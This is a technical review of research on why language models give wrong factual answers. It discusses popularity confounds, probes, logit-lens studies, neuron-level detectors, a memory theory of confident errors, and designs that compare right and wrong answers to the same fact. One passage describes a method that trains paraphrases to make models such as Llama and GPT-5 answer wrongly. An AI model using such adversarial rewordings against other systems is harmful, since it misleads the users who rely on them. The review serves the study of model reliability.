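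To retest the layer at which an answer forms, researchers would have to sort questions by both popularity and correctness, then compare right answers about popular subjects with right answers about obscure ones. Each pair of questions should also share the same answer. For example, the questions could ask who directed a famous film and an obscure one by the same director, so that the director's name is equally common in both cases. No such retest seems to exist.

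Testing the split between failed enrichment and failed extraction would take the most work. Pythia and GPT-J suit this test because their training data, the Pile, is public, so a researcher could count how often each subject appears with the true answer and compare right answers, failed enrichments and failed extractions at equal counts. The patching would have to include right answers about equally obscure subjects, to show whether early MLPs matter more for failed enrichments or for obscure names in general. No rerun with these controls appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026, but three studies from 2026 control for other factors.

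- *From Architecture to Output* (2026) compares Pythia with Mamba, an architecture without attention, in five pairs of models matched on training data and size. Removing attention left the rate of recall failures unchanged. This counts against treating late attention as the general cause of wrong answers, although Mamba must have some other way to select an answer, and that could fail just as often.
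- *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) compares wrong answers with right ones for which the model gives the correct concept similar total probability. In the right answers, the probability is concentrated on one way of writing the concept, and in the wrong ones it is spread over several. In Qwen and Llama chat models, 16% to 47% of wrong answers came with substantial probability on the right concept. The match is on the output, so it leaves popularity free to vary.
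- *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) keeps the learned facts the same and changes the form of the request. Models that had learned facts from declarative sentences scored zero when the request had the form of a list. Replacing one internal state, which reflects the context of the request, with the state from the declarative form raised accuracy to 0.963. Replacing the state at the subject's token had no effect, and neither did a random state of the same size.

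The last result is the clearest example of failed retrieval without a difference in popularity, because the models recall the same facts with one form of request but not another. It doesn't show how often ordinary errors have this cause, since Yu and colleagues' errors come from a mixture of subjects and wordings that appeared in the training text with very different frequencies.

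## Testing errors about well-known subjects

Models also make mistakes about famous people. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model may answer "Chicago" because his name and that city often occur together in text. Such mistakes are useful for a controlled comparison because their subjects are about as famous as those of correct answers, so an obscure name is unlikely to explain any difference inside the model. Cheang and colleagues grouped these associated errors separately and compared them with correct answers and with unassociated errors.

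### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

The facts came from Wikidata and gave a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Each of these four relations had one prompt template, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B answered with greedy decoding. A program extracted the name or date from each answer and compared it with the reference, and another language model judged the answers that did not match.

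To sort the wrong answers, they ran each prompt again with attention from the subject's tokens blocked. They measured how far this moved the output distribution from P to Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2.

The shift, measured in bits, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they share no tokens. Wrong answers with a shift larger than the average for all correct answers count as associated errors, and the rest count as unassociated errors.

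| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors make up 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's. They are rare in answers about obscure people. The next table divides LLaMA's answers into three bins by the subject's monthly page views and shows the lowest and highest.

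| Share of LLaMA's answers | Fewest page views | Most page views |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5% | 52% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |

Even for the most viewed people, about 70% of errors are unassociated, so an error about a famous person does not always come from the model following a strong but misleading association.

### Differences inside the model

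Cheang and colleagues then checked each step of the recall process. In LLaMA, the subject vectors had about the same average length for associated errors as for correct answers. For unassociated errors they were shorter in nearly all layers, by about 5% in layers 10 to 15. Cheang and colleagues trace the gap to the MLPs, whose output is larger when the input lines up with the main directions of the layer's weights. In both models, the subject vectors of unassociated errors lined up less well with those directions.

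In the middle layers, the attention contribution from the subject to the last position was as large for associated errors as for correct answers, but smaller for unassociated errors. This challenges the claim that strong attention to the subject indicates a correct answer.

They measured the cosine similarity between the last-position vectors of different prompts in the same group. It was about 0.9 for all three groups in early layers. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. They attribute this to a strong subject pushing each prompt's vector in its own direction, while a weak one leaves the vector close to what the template alone produces.

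In each of these results, the associated errors resemble the correct answers, and the unassociated errors differ from both. Popularity divides the groups in the same way, and the researchers did not match the groups on it. Pooling the relations could also have produced the similarity result. If one of the four templates supplied most of the unassociated errors, their vectors would be alike for that reason.

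### Detecting the two kinds of error

The detection test uses 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors for training and 200 of each for testing, repeated over five random splits. Three scores come from probes on the subject vector, the attention weights on the subject, and the last token's vector. The other two are the probability of the answer and the subject's page views. The table gives the average AUROC.

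| Score | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject vector | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Last token's vector | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Page views | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

Every score detects unassociated errors well, including page views, which contain no information about the model. For associated errors, page views and answer probability do no better than guessing, and the probes do only moderately better. The interval for the attention probe on Mistral runs from 0.50 to 0.67, so that probe may also be no better than guessing.

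The paper's appendix gives different figures for two of the Mistral rows. It lists 0.81 and 0.57 for page views, the scores that the main table gives for the subject-vector probe, and it lists 0.89 and 0.59 for the probe. One of the tables probably has a row in the wrong place. If the appendix is right, page views are still somewhat useful for detecting Mistral's associated errors, and the subject-vector probe scores only 0.02 higher.

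Cheang and colleagues also trained LLaMA to refuse questions. After training on questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% for questions it had answered correctly. Most of the training examples for refusal concerned obscure people, so the model may have learned to decline questions about unfamiliar names. When trained on questions that had led to associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

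### How balanced the comparison is

The comparison of associated errors with correct answers comes close to a matched comparison, although it was not designed as one. The selection rule keeps only errors in which the subject strongly affects the output. A subject has a strong effect when the model has read a lot about that person, so the rule favours popular subjects.

The rule also favours confident answers, because blocking the subject can shift a confident prediction more. Suppose the model spreads its probability over many names when the subject is blocked, and the subject's only effect is to raise one name. If that name reaches a probability of 0.8, the shift is 0.61 bits. If it reaches 0.2, the shift is 0.11 bits. Errors with low confidence therefore mostly fall into the unassociated group.

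AUROCs near 0.5 for page views and answer probability mean that neither correct answers nor associated errors tend to score higher overall, but the two distributions can still differ. LLaMA gives 2.5 correct answers for each associated error overall, about 5 in the lowest popularity bin, and about 3.7 in the highest. If the bins cover the whole dataset, the ratio in the middle bin must be below 2.5, so associated errors are relatively common for moderately popular people. A probe could learn that both very low and very high familiarity go with correct answers, a pattern that the AUROC of page views would not reveal.

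Associated errors and correct answers that are balanced on one measure of confidence can still differ on another. In a separate test, Cheang and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt and measured how well they agreed. This agreement score separated associated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.62 for both models, while answer probability scored 0.49 and 0.46. The best probes reached 0.69 and 0.63, so much of what they detect may be uncertainty that also appears in the models' answers.

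The groups may also differ in how often each relation appears, and a probe on the last token's vector can recognise the relation's template. Using a single threshold for all four relations could easily create this imbalance. The first token of a birth date is often a month or a digit, so blocking the subject may change it less than the first token of a spouse's name.

### What the labelling rule builds in

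Cheang and colleagues defined the groups by blocking attention, so a difference in attention between associated and unassociated errors is partly guaranteed, as they acknowledge. For independent evidence, they corrupted the subject's vectors in some runs and the last token's vector in others. Both corruptions changed the output much more for correct answers and associated errors than for unassociated errors.

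These interventions are less independent than they appear. The subject's vectors can affect the last position only through attention, so corrupting them interrupts much of the information flow that the rule uses. Corrupting the last token's vector tests something different, but its effect was measured with the same divergence, which is larger for confident predictions. The lengths of the subject vectors are better evidence because the rule does not use them, although popularity could explain that result.

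The rule also creates a difference between associated errors and correct answers. Every associated error has a shift above the average for correct answers, while many correct answers have a shift below it. If half of the correct answers fall below the average and the other half have shifts similar to those of the associated errors, the shift would separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. No probe scored that high on associated errors, so the labelling rule could explain the probes' remaining success even if they detect nothing about whether the answer is right.

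Applying the threshold to both associated errors and correct answers would remove this problem without new data, because both groups would then have to show the same minimum shift. The comparison would still answer a limited question, because the shift is a result of the recall process. Selecting errors with a large shift leaves out those in which the subject's information never reached the last position, so the remaining errors resemble successful recall partly because of how they were selected. Matching on a mediator can hide part of a mechanism in a similar way.

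Researchers could also define associated errors without the model's internal states. If the training data is public, they could count how often the subject occurs with the wrong answer and call the error associated if the count is high. This would directly test whether a misleading association in the training text leads the model to process an error like a correct answer.

### Right and wrong answers at equal confidence

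Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, chose their groups by confidence. They asked the base and chat versions of five models 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. The base version is trained only to predict text, and the chat version is made from it by further training. They defined confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and looked at errors with a confidence of at least 0.95.

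Base models made between 38 and 104 such errors, and chat models between 560 and 2,061. The paper reports these counts inconsistently. It gives 1,366 for Mistral's chat model in one table and 1,630 in others, and 1,768 and 924 for Qwen3-8B's. The increase from base to chat models is large with either set of figures. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493 as false. Chat models therefore make enough confident errors for a matched comparison, while base models make very few.

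Huang and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer of the Mistral-7B chat model to compare 500 confident errors with 500 equally confident correct answers. In both groups, the eventual answer became the top token only in the last 15% of the layers. Until then, the top token's logit was at most 0.3 above the runner-up's. The lead then grew to more than 4 within three layers, and a lead of 4 makes the top token about 55 times as probable as the runner-up. The researchers conclude that a confident error gives no early warning inside the model.

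That conclusion goes beyond what the test shows. Both measures describe how strongly the model favours its top token, whichever token that is, and both groups were selected to end with a strong preference. A probe trained on the activations could find differences that these measures miss. Averaging over tokens can also hide a less certain start to a long answer, so the groups may still differ in confidence at the first token.

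The researchers did find a difference in the rank of the true answer. Its first token was the top prediction in 94.4% of the correct answers and 3.8% of the errors. Most of this gap follows from the definitions, because a confident correct answer has to begin with a token that the model ranks highly. The rank of the true answer among the errors is more informative. Its first token ranked below 50th in more than 35% of them, which the researchers take as evidence that these errors are not near misses. But in up to about 60% of the errors, the true token ranked between 2nd and 50th out of 32,768, within the top 0.2% of the vocabulary. As with Yu and colleagues' rule for failed extraction, these cases need a baseline from unrelated subjects.

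The paper's main analysis of these ranks pools subjects of all popularity levels. A breakdown by popularity would show whether the correct answer ranks higher when the model makes errors about famous people. If a model gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace because it has learned to associate him with both Chicago and Honolulu, Honolulu should rank high. For an obscure person, the model may never have learned the birthplace, in which case the true city should rank no higher than it does for unrelated people.

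The subjects in the two groups could also differ in popularity. The researchers sampled the groups by confidence and correctness, and the confident errors came disproportionately from subjects with 10 to 10,000 monthly page views. If the confident correct answers concern better-known subjects, the groups differ in training exposure despite their similar confidence. Selecting errors by high confidence is therefore a poor way to find errors about well-known subjects.

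Sampling several answers did little to identify errors in the chat models. Semantic entropy separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in chat models. In 68.4% of the chat models' confident errors, ten further samples repeated the same wrong name. Cheang and colleagues' score of 0.62 for agreement between samples came from base models, so it may not apply to the assistants that people use.

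### Neurons that predict errors

Other researchers have looked for a general signal of hallucination without separating errors about famous subjects from the rest. Gao, Chen and colleagues (*H-Neurons*, 2025) searched for this signal in single MLP neurons in six models. They sampled several answers to each TriviaQA question and measured each neuron's contribution as the length of its output divided by the length of the whole layer's output. They trained a logistic regression on these contributions, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Fewer than one neuron in a thousand kept a nonzero weight, and they call those that predict errors H-Neurons.

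A classifier using these neurons was right 70% to 84% of the time on TriviaQA, compared with 56% to 68% for one using the same number of random neurons. It also did better than the random-neuron classifier in every model on other general questions and on biomedical ones. Its accuracy varied widely on questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". It was 96.7% for Llama-3.3-70B but 43.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, where the random-neuron classifier reached 50.6%.

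Comparing the selected neurons with random ones shows whether they carry more information than average, but not what that information is about. The paper reports no detection baseline based on page views or answer probability. Either could have done well on TriviaQA, where the errors probably concern less familiar subjects. When Gao and colleagues amplified the selected neurons, the models accepted false premises, misleading context and harmful instructions more often. They interpret this as a general tendency to comply with requests. A neuron for that tendency could predict errors without representing whether the model knows the fact, because the model answers when it should decline.

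*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search with Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Detection worked again. For Gemma 3 4B, between four and nine of its 348,160 neurons gave AUROCs of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on web questions.

The choice of neurons was much less stable. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the selection, so the regression could have picked other neurons and worked about as well. When the researchers resampled the data, the overlap between the selected sets was 0.45 to 0.69, where 1 means identical sets. They also refitted the regression with a penalty that spreads weight over correlated neurons, and at most a quarter of the original selection remained among the top neurons.

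If the neurons cause errors, setting them to zero should make the model more accurate. On TriviaQA, zeroing them lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop also occurred with random neurons. Cavus and colleagues interpret the remaining drop as confirmation that the neurons have a causal role, but it is small and in the wrong direction for neurons that cause errors.

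Their five checks cover correlated neurons, resampling, the choice of penalty, random interventions and overlap between datasets and models. None of them matches the known and unknown questions on popularity or confidence. The labelling rule probably makes both imbalances worse, because it keeps only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten samples or in none. A question that the model answers correctly with probability 0.93 per sample is labelled known only about half the time, so the model is very confident about nearly all the known facts. The unknown facts can include any mixture of confident errors and scattered guesses. Refusals also count as wrong, so a neuron that responds to refusals would help the classifier.

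### A single direction that separates true from false texts

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on labelled texts that the models had not written, such as true and false answers to the same question in TruthfulQA. They recorded the whole activation vector at the last token. A logistic regression on these vectors reached an average AUROC of 0.952, and the single direction from the average vector for true texts to the average for false texts reached 0.834. Removing that direction reduced the detection AUROC to 0.499, about chance.

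Much of the last result is a mathematical consequence of the method. If δ is the difference between the two class averages, projecting it out leaves both classes with the same average along every remaining direction. A linear probe works mainly by using differences in averages, so it has almost nothing left to use. The same method would have this effect on a linear probe for fame or name length. The result shows that the labels are linearly detectable in these vectors but gives little information about what the direction represents.

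The controls are more thorough than those in the neuron studies. A score based on text length reached an AUROC of at most 0.61, removing the influence of length changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.003, and random labels gave 0.500. Scores based on the entropy and perplexity of the model's predictions averaged only 0.53, so output confidence is unlikely to explain the probe's success. Two texts that answer the same question share a subject, so the subject's popularity is the same for both. The answers can still differ in popularity and wording, and the controls in the main text cover neither.

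The signal may also be specific to the kind of text. The directions from the three datasets were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.12. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and colleagues applied the direction from supplied texts to 817 answers that the model wrote itself. The AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.477, and the direction from supplied texts was close to perpendicular to the one from the model's own answers. A probe that detects false text in its input therefore may not detect the model's own errors, and only those errors bear on the difference between known and unknown facts.

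They also found that the signal is spread across many neurons. A probe on 200 selected neurons reached 98.3% of the AUROC of a probe on all neurons, and a probe on 100 random neurons still reached an AUROC of 0.84. Only four of the top 20 neurons were the same across splits of the data. These results agree with those of Cavus and colleagues and are another reason to doubt that a few particular neurons hold the signal.

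### Why some false claims get the confidence of facts

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, argue that even an ideally trained model with limited memory should give some false claims the same confidence as true ones. They treat the model as a device that stores n facts out of a much larger set of plausible claims. For any claim, it returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the claim is to be one of the stored facts. Let μ_K be the distribution of scores for facts and μ_N the distribution for false claims. They prove that, when facts are a tiny share of all claims, the least memory needed per fact is

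KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) bits.

A model needs memory to make the scores of facts stand out from the scores of everything else. If it gave facts and false claims the same distribution of scores, it would need no memory for them.

They then ask which distributions need the least memory for a given average loss. The loss is −ln(score) for a fact and −ln(1 − score) for a false claim, so a confident mistake costs much more than a hesitant one. One might expect the best model to give uncertain claims middling scores. The proof shows that a single solution is optimal. Every fact gets the same high score x\*, a fraction q\* of the false claims also get x\*, and all other false claims get zero. With ε_K and ε_N for the permitted average losses on facts and false claims,

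x\* = e^(−ε_K),  q\* = ε_N / (−ln(1 − x\*)),

and the memory needed per fact is log₂(1/q\*) bits.

A model saves memory only when it gives a false claim the same score as some facts, because then it doesn't have to distinguish them. A middling score that no fact has adds to the loss without saving memory. If the model has enough memory to distinguish a false claim from the facts, it should give the claim a score of zero, which adds nothing to the loss.

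Suppose a model has to store the birthplaces of many people, each with 1,000 candidate cities. With 10 bits per fact, q\* is 1/1,024, so on average about one false city per person gets the same score as the true one. A model that picked at random among the top-scoring cities would be right for about 64% of people. With 13 bits per fact, a false city ties with the true one for about one person in eight, and the model would be right for about 94%. Because the scores are tied, no confidence threshold could remove these errors without also removing the facts. The calculation is approximate because the theory assumes that facts are scattered at random over all claims, while each person here has exactly one birthplace.

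The argument relies on several assumptions:

- The facts follow no pattern, so the model can't infer one from another.
- Facts are a vanishingly small share of all plausible claims.
- Any claim outside the stored set counts as false, even if it happens to be true in the world.
- The model uses its memory for these facts as efficiently as possible, given the logarithmic loss.
- The permitted losses are too small to meet by giving every claim the same score, which requires e^(−ε_K) + e^(−ε_N) > 1.

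Real training does not exactly meet the theory's conditions. Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Some false strings scored as high as the true ones, and the measured divergence was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the same losses. When they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 identification numbers, either random or taken from real books, the divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum. These models only judged whether a string was in the stored set, whereas answering an open question also requires a model to produce the candidates.

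The memory bound also applies to probes. A probe also computes a score from the model's weights and a claim, so it can't distinguish the facts better than the model's memory allows unless its own training supplies further information about them. It could still outperform the output probability, since a real model does not use its memory perfectly and its output may discard information that the activations contain.

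The theory treats all facts alike, regardless of popularity. In the optimal solution, any false claims could share the facts' score, whereas the false answers in associated errors tend to be closely connected with the subject, like "Chicago" for Obama. The argument can explain why a model with limited memory makes confident errors, but it can't predict which subjects they will be about.

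## Testing the same fact when it is answered rightly and wrongly

Even two equally famous people differ in ways that a balance table leaves out. Researchers can avoid comparing different subjects by asking a model for the same fact in several wordings, then comparing the runs that give the right answer with those that don't. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Canada is the city of" with "Ottawa", but gives "Toronto" when the prompt is "What is the capital of Canada? It is the city of". Canada's popularity, its training exposure, the tokens of its name and the true answer are the same in both runs, so they can't explain an internal difference between the two. That difference must come from the wording or its effects on the model.

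### Following the answer through the layers

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, applied this design mainly to Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023. They rewrote the prompts of CounterFact with three or four templates per relation, producing more than 30,000 prompts. They also expanded openings with several natural continuations, such as changing "plays as" to "plays in the position of" for questions about athletes. They counted a greedily decoded answer as right if the true object appeared in its first ten tokens. They included a fact in the comparison if the model got it right in at least one wording and wrong in at least one other.

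For each of these facts, they took one run that gave the right answer and one that gave a wrong answer. In both runs, they tracked the first token of the right answer through the layers at the prompt's last position. In the wrong run, they also tracked the first token of the wrong answer. Besides the logit lens, they used the tuned lens, which makes early layers easier to read by first passing each layer's vector through a transformation trained to predict the model's final output.

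When the model answered correctly, the answer's probability typically rose steeply around layer 20 of 32. When it answered wrongly, the logit lens showed the wrong answer only in the last two layers, but the tuned lens gave it some probability well before layer 20. The right answer's probability usually stayed near zero throughout the wrong run, though in some cases it rose in the middle layers and then fell.

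The next table gives the share of runs in which each token ranked first or in the top five. For each relation, Jiang and colleagues chose the layer with the highest share among those before the output, then averaged these shares over relations.

| Token | Ranked first | Ranked in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the right run | 77.6% | 93.2% |
| Right answer in the wrong run | 31.3% | 56.7% |
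| Wrong answer in the wrong run | 68.0% | 92.7% |

They conclude that these errors come from failed recall. The gap between 77.6% and 31.3% is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it follows from how the runs were sorted. The model's top token at the last layer is the right answer in one run and something else in the other, and the layers just before the output tend to agree with the last one. The 31.3% is more informative, because it means that in nearly a third of wrong runs the right answer ranked first at some layer and then dropped. Some of these cases may be chance, since an answer such as "Europe" could rank first for many subjects.

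Jiang and colleagues also measured how much each attention and MLP layer raised or lowered a token. In right runs, both kinds of layer contributed about equally, mostly around layer 20. In wrong runs, the last MLPs pushed the right answer down and the wrong one up. They also set the output of single components to zero in over 200 pairs of runs. Zeroing components at the subject's position had much less effect in wrong runs, which they interpret as poor processing of the subject.

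A wrong answer that has little to do with the subject would produce the same result, and many of their wrong answers are like this. They sorted 204 errors by hand, of which 109 named a wrong entity, 38 expressed uncertainty and 57 were irrelevant text. Asked "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", the model replied that this was not clear from the biographical information. The token they followed through the layers here was presumably "not", which is a likely word after "It is" whoever the question concerns. The tuned lens could therefore pick it up early without the model processing anything about Isaac Barrow. Repeating the analysis on only the errors that name a wrong entity would show how much of the early signal comes from such common continuations.

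### The classifier

Jiang and colleagues then trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to tell runs with right answers from runs with wrong ones. Its input was the probability, at every layer, of the first token of the language model's own answer, so it did not require the true answer. They shuffled all these probability curves and held out 20% for testing. The table gives the classifier's accuracy.

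| Input curves | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat | OPT 6.7B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.839 | 0.849 | 0.856 | 0.824 |
| Tuned lens | 0.854 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.764 |
| Both | 0.879 | 0.878 | 0.865 | 0.822 |

The logit-lens curve ends at the model's output, so the classifier's input includes the model's confidence in its first token. A baseline that used only this confidence would show how much the earlier layers add, but the paper compares only the two lenses and their combination. Huang and colleagues' result for the Mistral chat model suggests that the earlier layers may add little, since right and wrong answers of equal confidence emerged at the same depth in that model.

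Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested this more directly in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They combined the information available from a model's output into one strong baseline. Adding the hidden states, with the same data splits, raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. They did not ask about the same fact in several wordings, but their result is a reason to doubt that a classifier's accuracy of 0.88 reflects much beyond confidence.

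The random split causes a second problem, because curves from the same fact or template can appear in both the training and the test set. If question templates fail more often than statement templates, the classifier can score well by recognising the curves typical of questions. Popularity can also become a confound again. Suppose the model answers popular facts correctly in three of four wordings and obscure facts in one of four. If the data include every run and equal numbers of popular and obscure facts, popular facts make up 75% of the right runs and 25% of the wrong ones. Using exactly one right and one wrong run per fact removes this imbalance.

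### Errors that rephrasing corrects

A comparison within one fact needs at least one right answer, so it can't include facts that a model gets wrong in every wording. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, estimated how many errors this leaves out. They took questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, and asked each again in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five sampling settings. They sorted the errors into three types:

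- A *semantic illusion* is an error that at least one of these variations corrects.
- A *confabulation* is an error that no variation corrects, with the model never expressing uncertainty.
- *Expressed uncertainty* covers questions that the model never gets right and for which it admits doubt at least once.

With ten paraphrases and instructions that asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were correctable, 36% recurred and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. When the instructions also allowed "I don't know", the correctable share was similar, at 64%, but the recurring share fell to 4% and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32%.

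With this design, Jiang and colleagues can therefore study only the correctable errors, roughly three in five here. Their wrong runs also include admissions of uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues don't count as hallucinations, so a difference between right and wrong runs may partly be a difference between answering and declining to answer.

The two kinds of error also respond differently to attempts at correction. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed about the same share of both (36% of correctable errors and 34% of recurring ones, without the instruction that allows doubt). Among the errors they caught, correction succeeded for 29.5% of the correctable ones and 3.9% of the recurring ones. Kim and colleagues point out that the methods were given only the original prompt, so the labels did not leak into the test. Even so, the labelling alone makes some gap likely, because a model that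 answers some paraphrases correctly will also sometimes answer correctly after other small changes.

A recurring error does not prove that the model lacks the fact. Kim and colleagues call the recurring share an upper bound, because testing another paraphrase can move an error from the recurring group to the correctable group but never back. The labels are fairly stable, though. Labels based on ten paraphrases agreed with those based on all 30 at a kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Some recurring errors may also involve facts that the model has encoded and would recall if it saw the source passage.

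### Facts at the edge of the model's ability

Most correctable errors were on facts that the model got wrong under most paraphrases. For the median correctable error, about 5 of the 30 paraphrases produced the right answer in Gemma and about 4 in Llama. A study with only four paraphrases would find a right answer for about half of such facts (54% in Gemma and 45% in Llama) and would classify the rest as recurring errors.

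The design also favours facts that the model gets right about half the time. If the model is right on half of all possible wordings, four wordings chosen at random will include both right and wrong answers 88% of the time, compared with 19% if it is right on 95% of them. Facts that the model always gets right or always gets wrong never appear, although these may be the clearest cases of knowledge and ignorance. An internal difference found this way describes what separates right from wrong answers on uncertain facts, and it may be absent when a model has learned nothing about the subject.

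A model can also give a right answer by guessing. Suppose it has never learned a fact and, for each wording, picks independently from five equally plausible answers. The chance of at least one right and one wrong answer in four wordings is 1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴ = 59%. Real guesses repeat across wordings, so the true figure would be lower, but several of Jiang and colleagues' relations, such as a country's continent or official language, have few plausible answers, which makes lucky guesses more likely. Kim and colleagues showed that their paraphrases did not make the true answer more probable on average. This rules out hints in the paraphrases, but not lucky guesses.

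Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, chose facts further from the boundary between known and unknown. They selected questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then looked for equivalent prompts that produced an error. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Steering corrected up to 22% of these errors, but less than 8% of errors on facts that the models consistently got wrong. They take this as evidence that the models had stored the facts they answered correctly when asked directly.

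The comparison supports that conclusion, but it doesn't establish what the steering repaired. The direct prompt had already produced the right answer, so steering could work by undoing the effect of the altered prompt. Simhi and colleagues also found that probes for these errors in one error-inducing prompt setting worked in another. This is a useful check because a probe that had only learned to recognise one wording should fail on the next.

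### Separating the answer from the wording

When the fact and its subject are fixed, something else in the prompt has to vary. Comparing a right and a wrong answer sampled from the same prompt doesn't help, because the model's activations are identical up to the first answer token.

Jiang and colleagues' templates differ in several ways at once. The subject comes first in "[Subject]'s capital is" and late in "The capital city of [subject] is", which changes what the subject's vector can contain. One birthplace template names the person twice. Some prompts end with "the city of", which almost forces the next word to be a city, while others end with "It is", which also allows "a", "not" or "located". The meaning can also change, since a person may be "originally from" a city without having been born there.

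Irrelevant changes to a prompt can change which answer a model gives. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave 31 models a statement that contradicted what they had memorised and tested which answer they chose. The wording of the question alone moved the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points, and unrelated filler text sometimes had a similar effect to text supporting the statement. A longer wording may therefore shift the answer without adding relevant information.

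Length does not seem to explain every failure. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but lead to wrong answers. On SimpleQuestions, a single paraphrase turned 35% of Llama 3.1 8B's previously right answers wrong, and 10% of GPT-5's. With five paraphrases, Llama made at least one error on 71% of the questions and GPT-5 on 26%. In Qwen2.5-3B, the harmful and harmless paraphrases overlapped heavily in word count and grammatical depth.

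That study also comes closest to repeating Jiang and colleagues' layer analysis on recent models. In its example, logit-lens readings in the later layers shifted towards the right answer for the original question and towards the wrong answer for the paraphrase. This agrees with the 2024 result, but it is only an illustration and does not control for confidence.

Calderon and colleagues detected no significant effect of phrasing in 104 tests on 13 models, but this does not necessarily contradict these findings, because they compared the overall distributions of performance for two phrasings. A model could answer 60% of questions correctly with each phrasing while a tenth of the questions changed from right to wrong and another tenth from wrong to right. The distributions would be much the same, but a fifth of the facts would supply both a right and a wrong run. Their paraphrases were also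 ordinary rewordings, while *Hallucination-R1* trained its generator to find damaging ones.

Researchers can separate the effect of wording from that of correctness by using some facts that the model answers rightly only in one wording and others that it answers rightly only in the other. The invented example below has 100 facts, each asked as a statement and as a question. The statement form raises an internal score by 0.20 whether or not the answer is right, and a right answer raises it by 0.05.

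| Facts | Score for the statement | Score for the question | Right run minus wrong run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 right only as a statement | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20 right only as a question | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.15 |

The average difference over all 100 facts is 0.17, more than three times the true effect. Weighting the two rows equally gives (0.25 − 0.15) / 2 = 0.05, which is the true effect, because the effect of wording cancels out. Each fact is still its own control, so popularity doesn't enter the calculation. The method assumes that the statement form has the same effect on both groups of facts, which may be false if the groups involve different relations. Researchers should therefore apply it to each relation separately, and test any probe on wordings that were not in its training data.

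The wording of a prompt can change a model's confidence without changing what it recalls. A prompt ending in "the city of" concentrates probability on cities and usually raises the top answer's probability. If the prompts answered rightly mostly have such endings, an unadjusted difference between right and wrong runs in the late layers will partly measure how much the ending narrows the possible answers. Keeping the ending identical and changing only the words before it is a better control than matching the runs on confidence, which would not fix the problem because confidence may also be a result of successful recall.

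The right answer's appearance in a middle layer does not prove that a run is going well. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B on counting to 10 with five prompt wordings. Just before layer 26, the logit lens gave 10 for the original wording, but the model answered 14. For another wording, the logit lens gave 8 at that point and the model answered 10. Because this is a counting task, it shows only that such mismatches can happen.

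*Paths Not Taken* (2025) found a similar mismatch for facts asked in other languages. The English answer appeared around layer 21, but the model often failed to turn it into the right word in the prompt's language. Accuracy was 21.3% on the factual questions and 56.1% when the model only had to translate the answers. This comparison holds the fact fixed, but changing the language also changes the tokens of many subjects' names.

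### The same question at two points in training

A researcher can also keep the prompt identical and change the model. Developers of some open models, including OLMo and Pythia, publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If a model gets a fact wrong at one checkpoint and right at a later one, the researcher can run the same prompt through both. This keeps the prompt's wording and length, the subject's position and the subject's popularity in the world the same.

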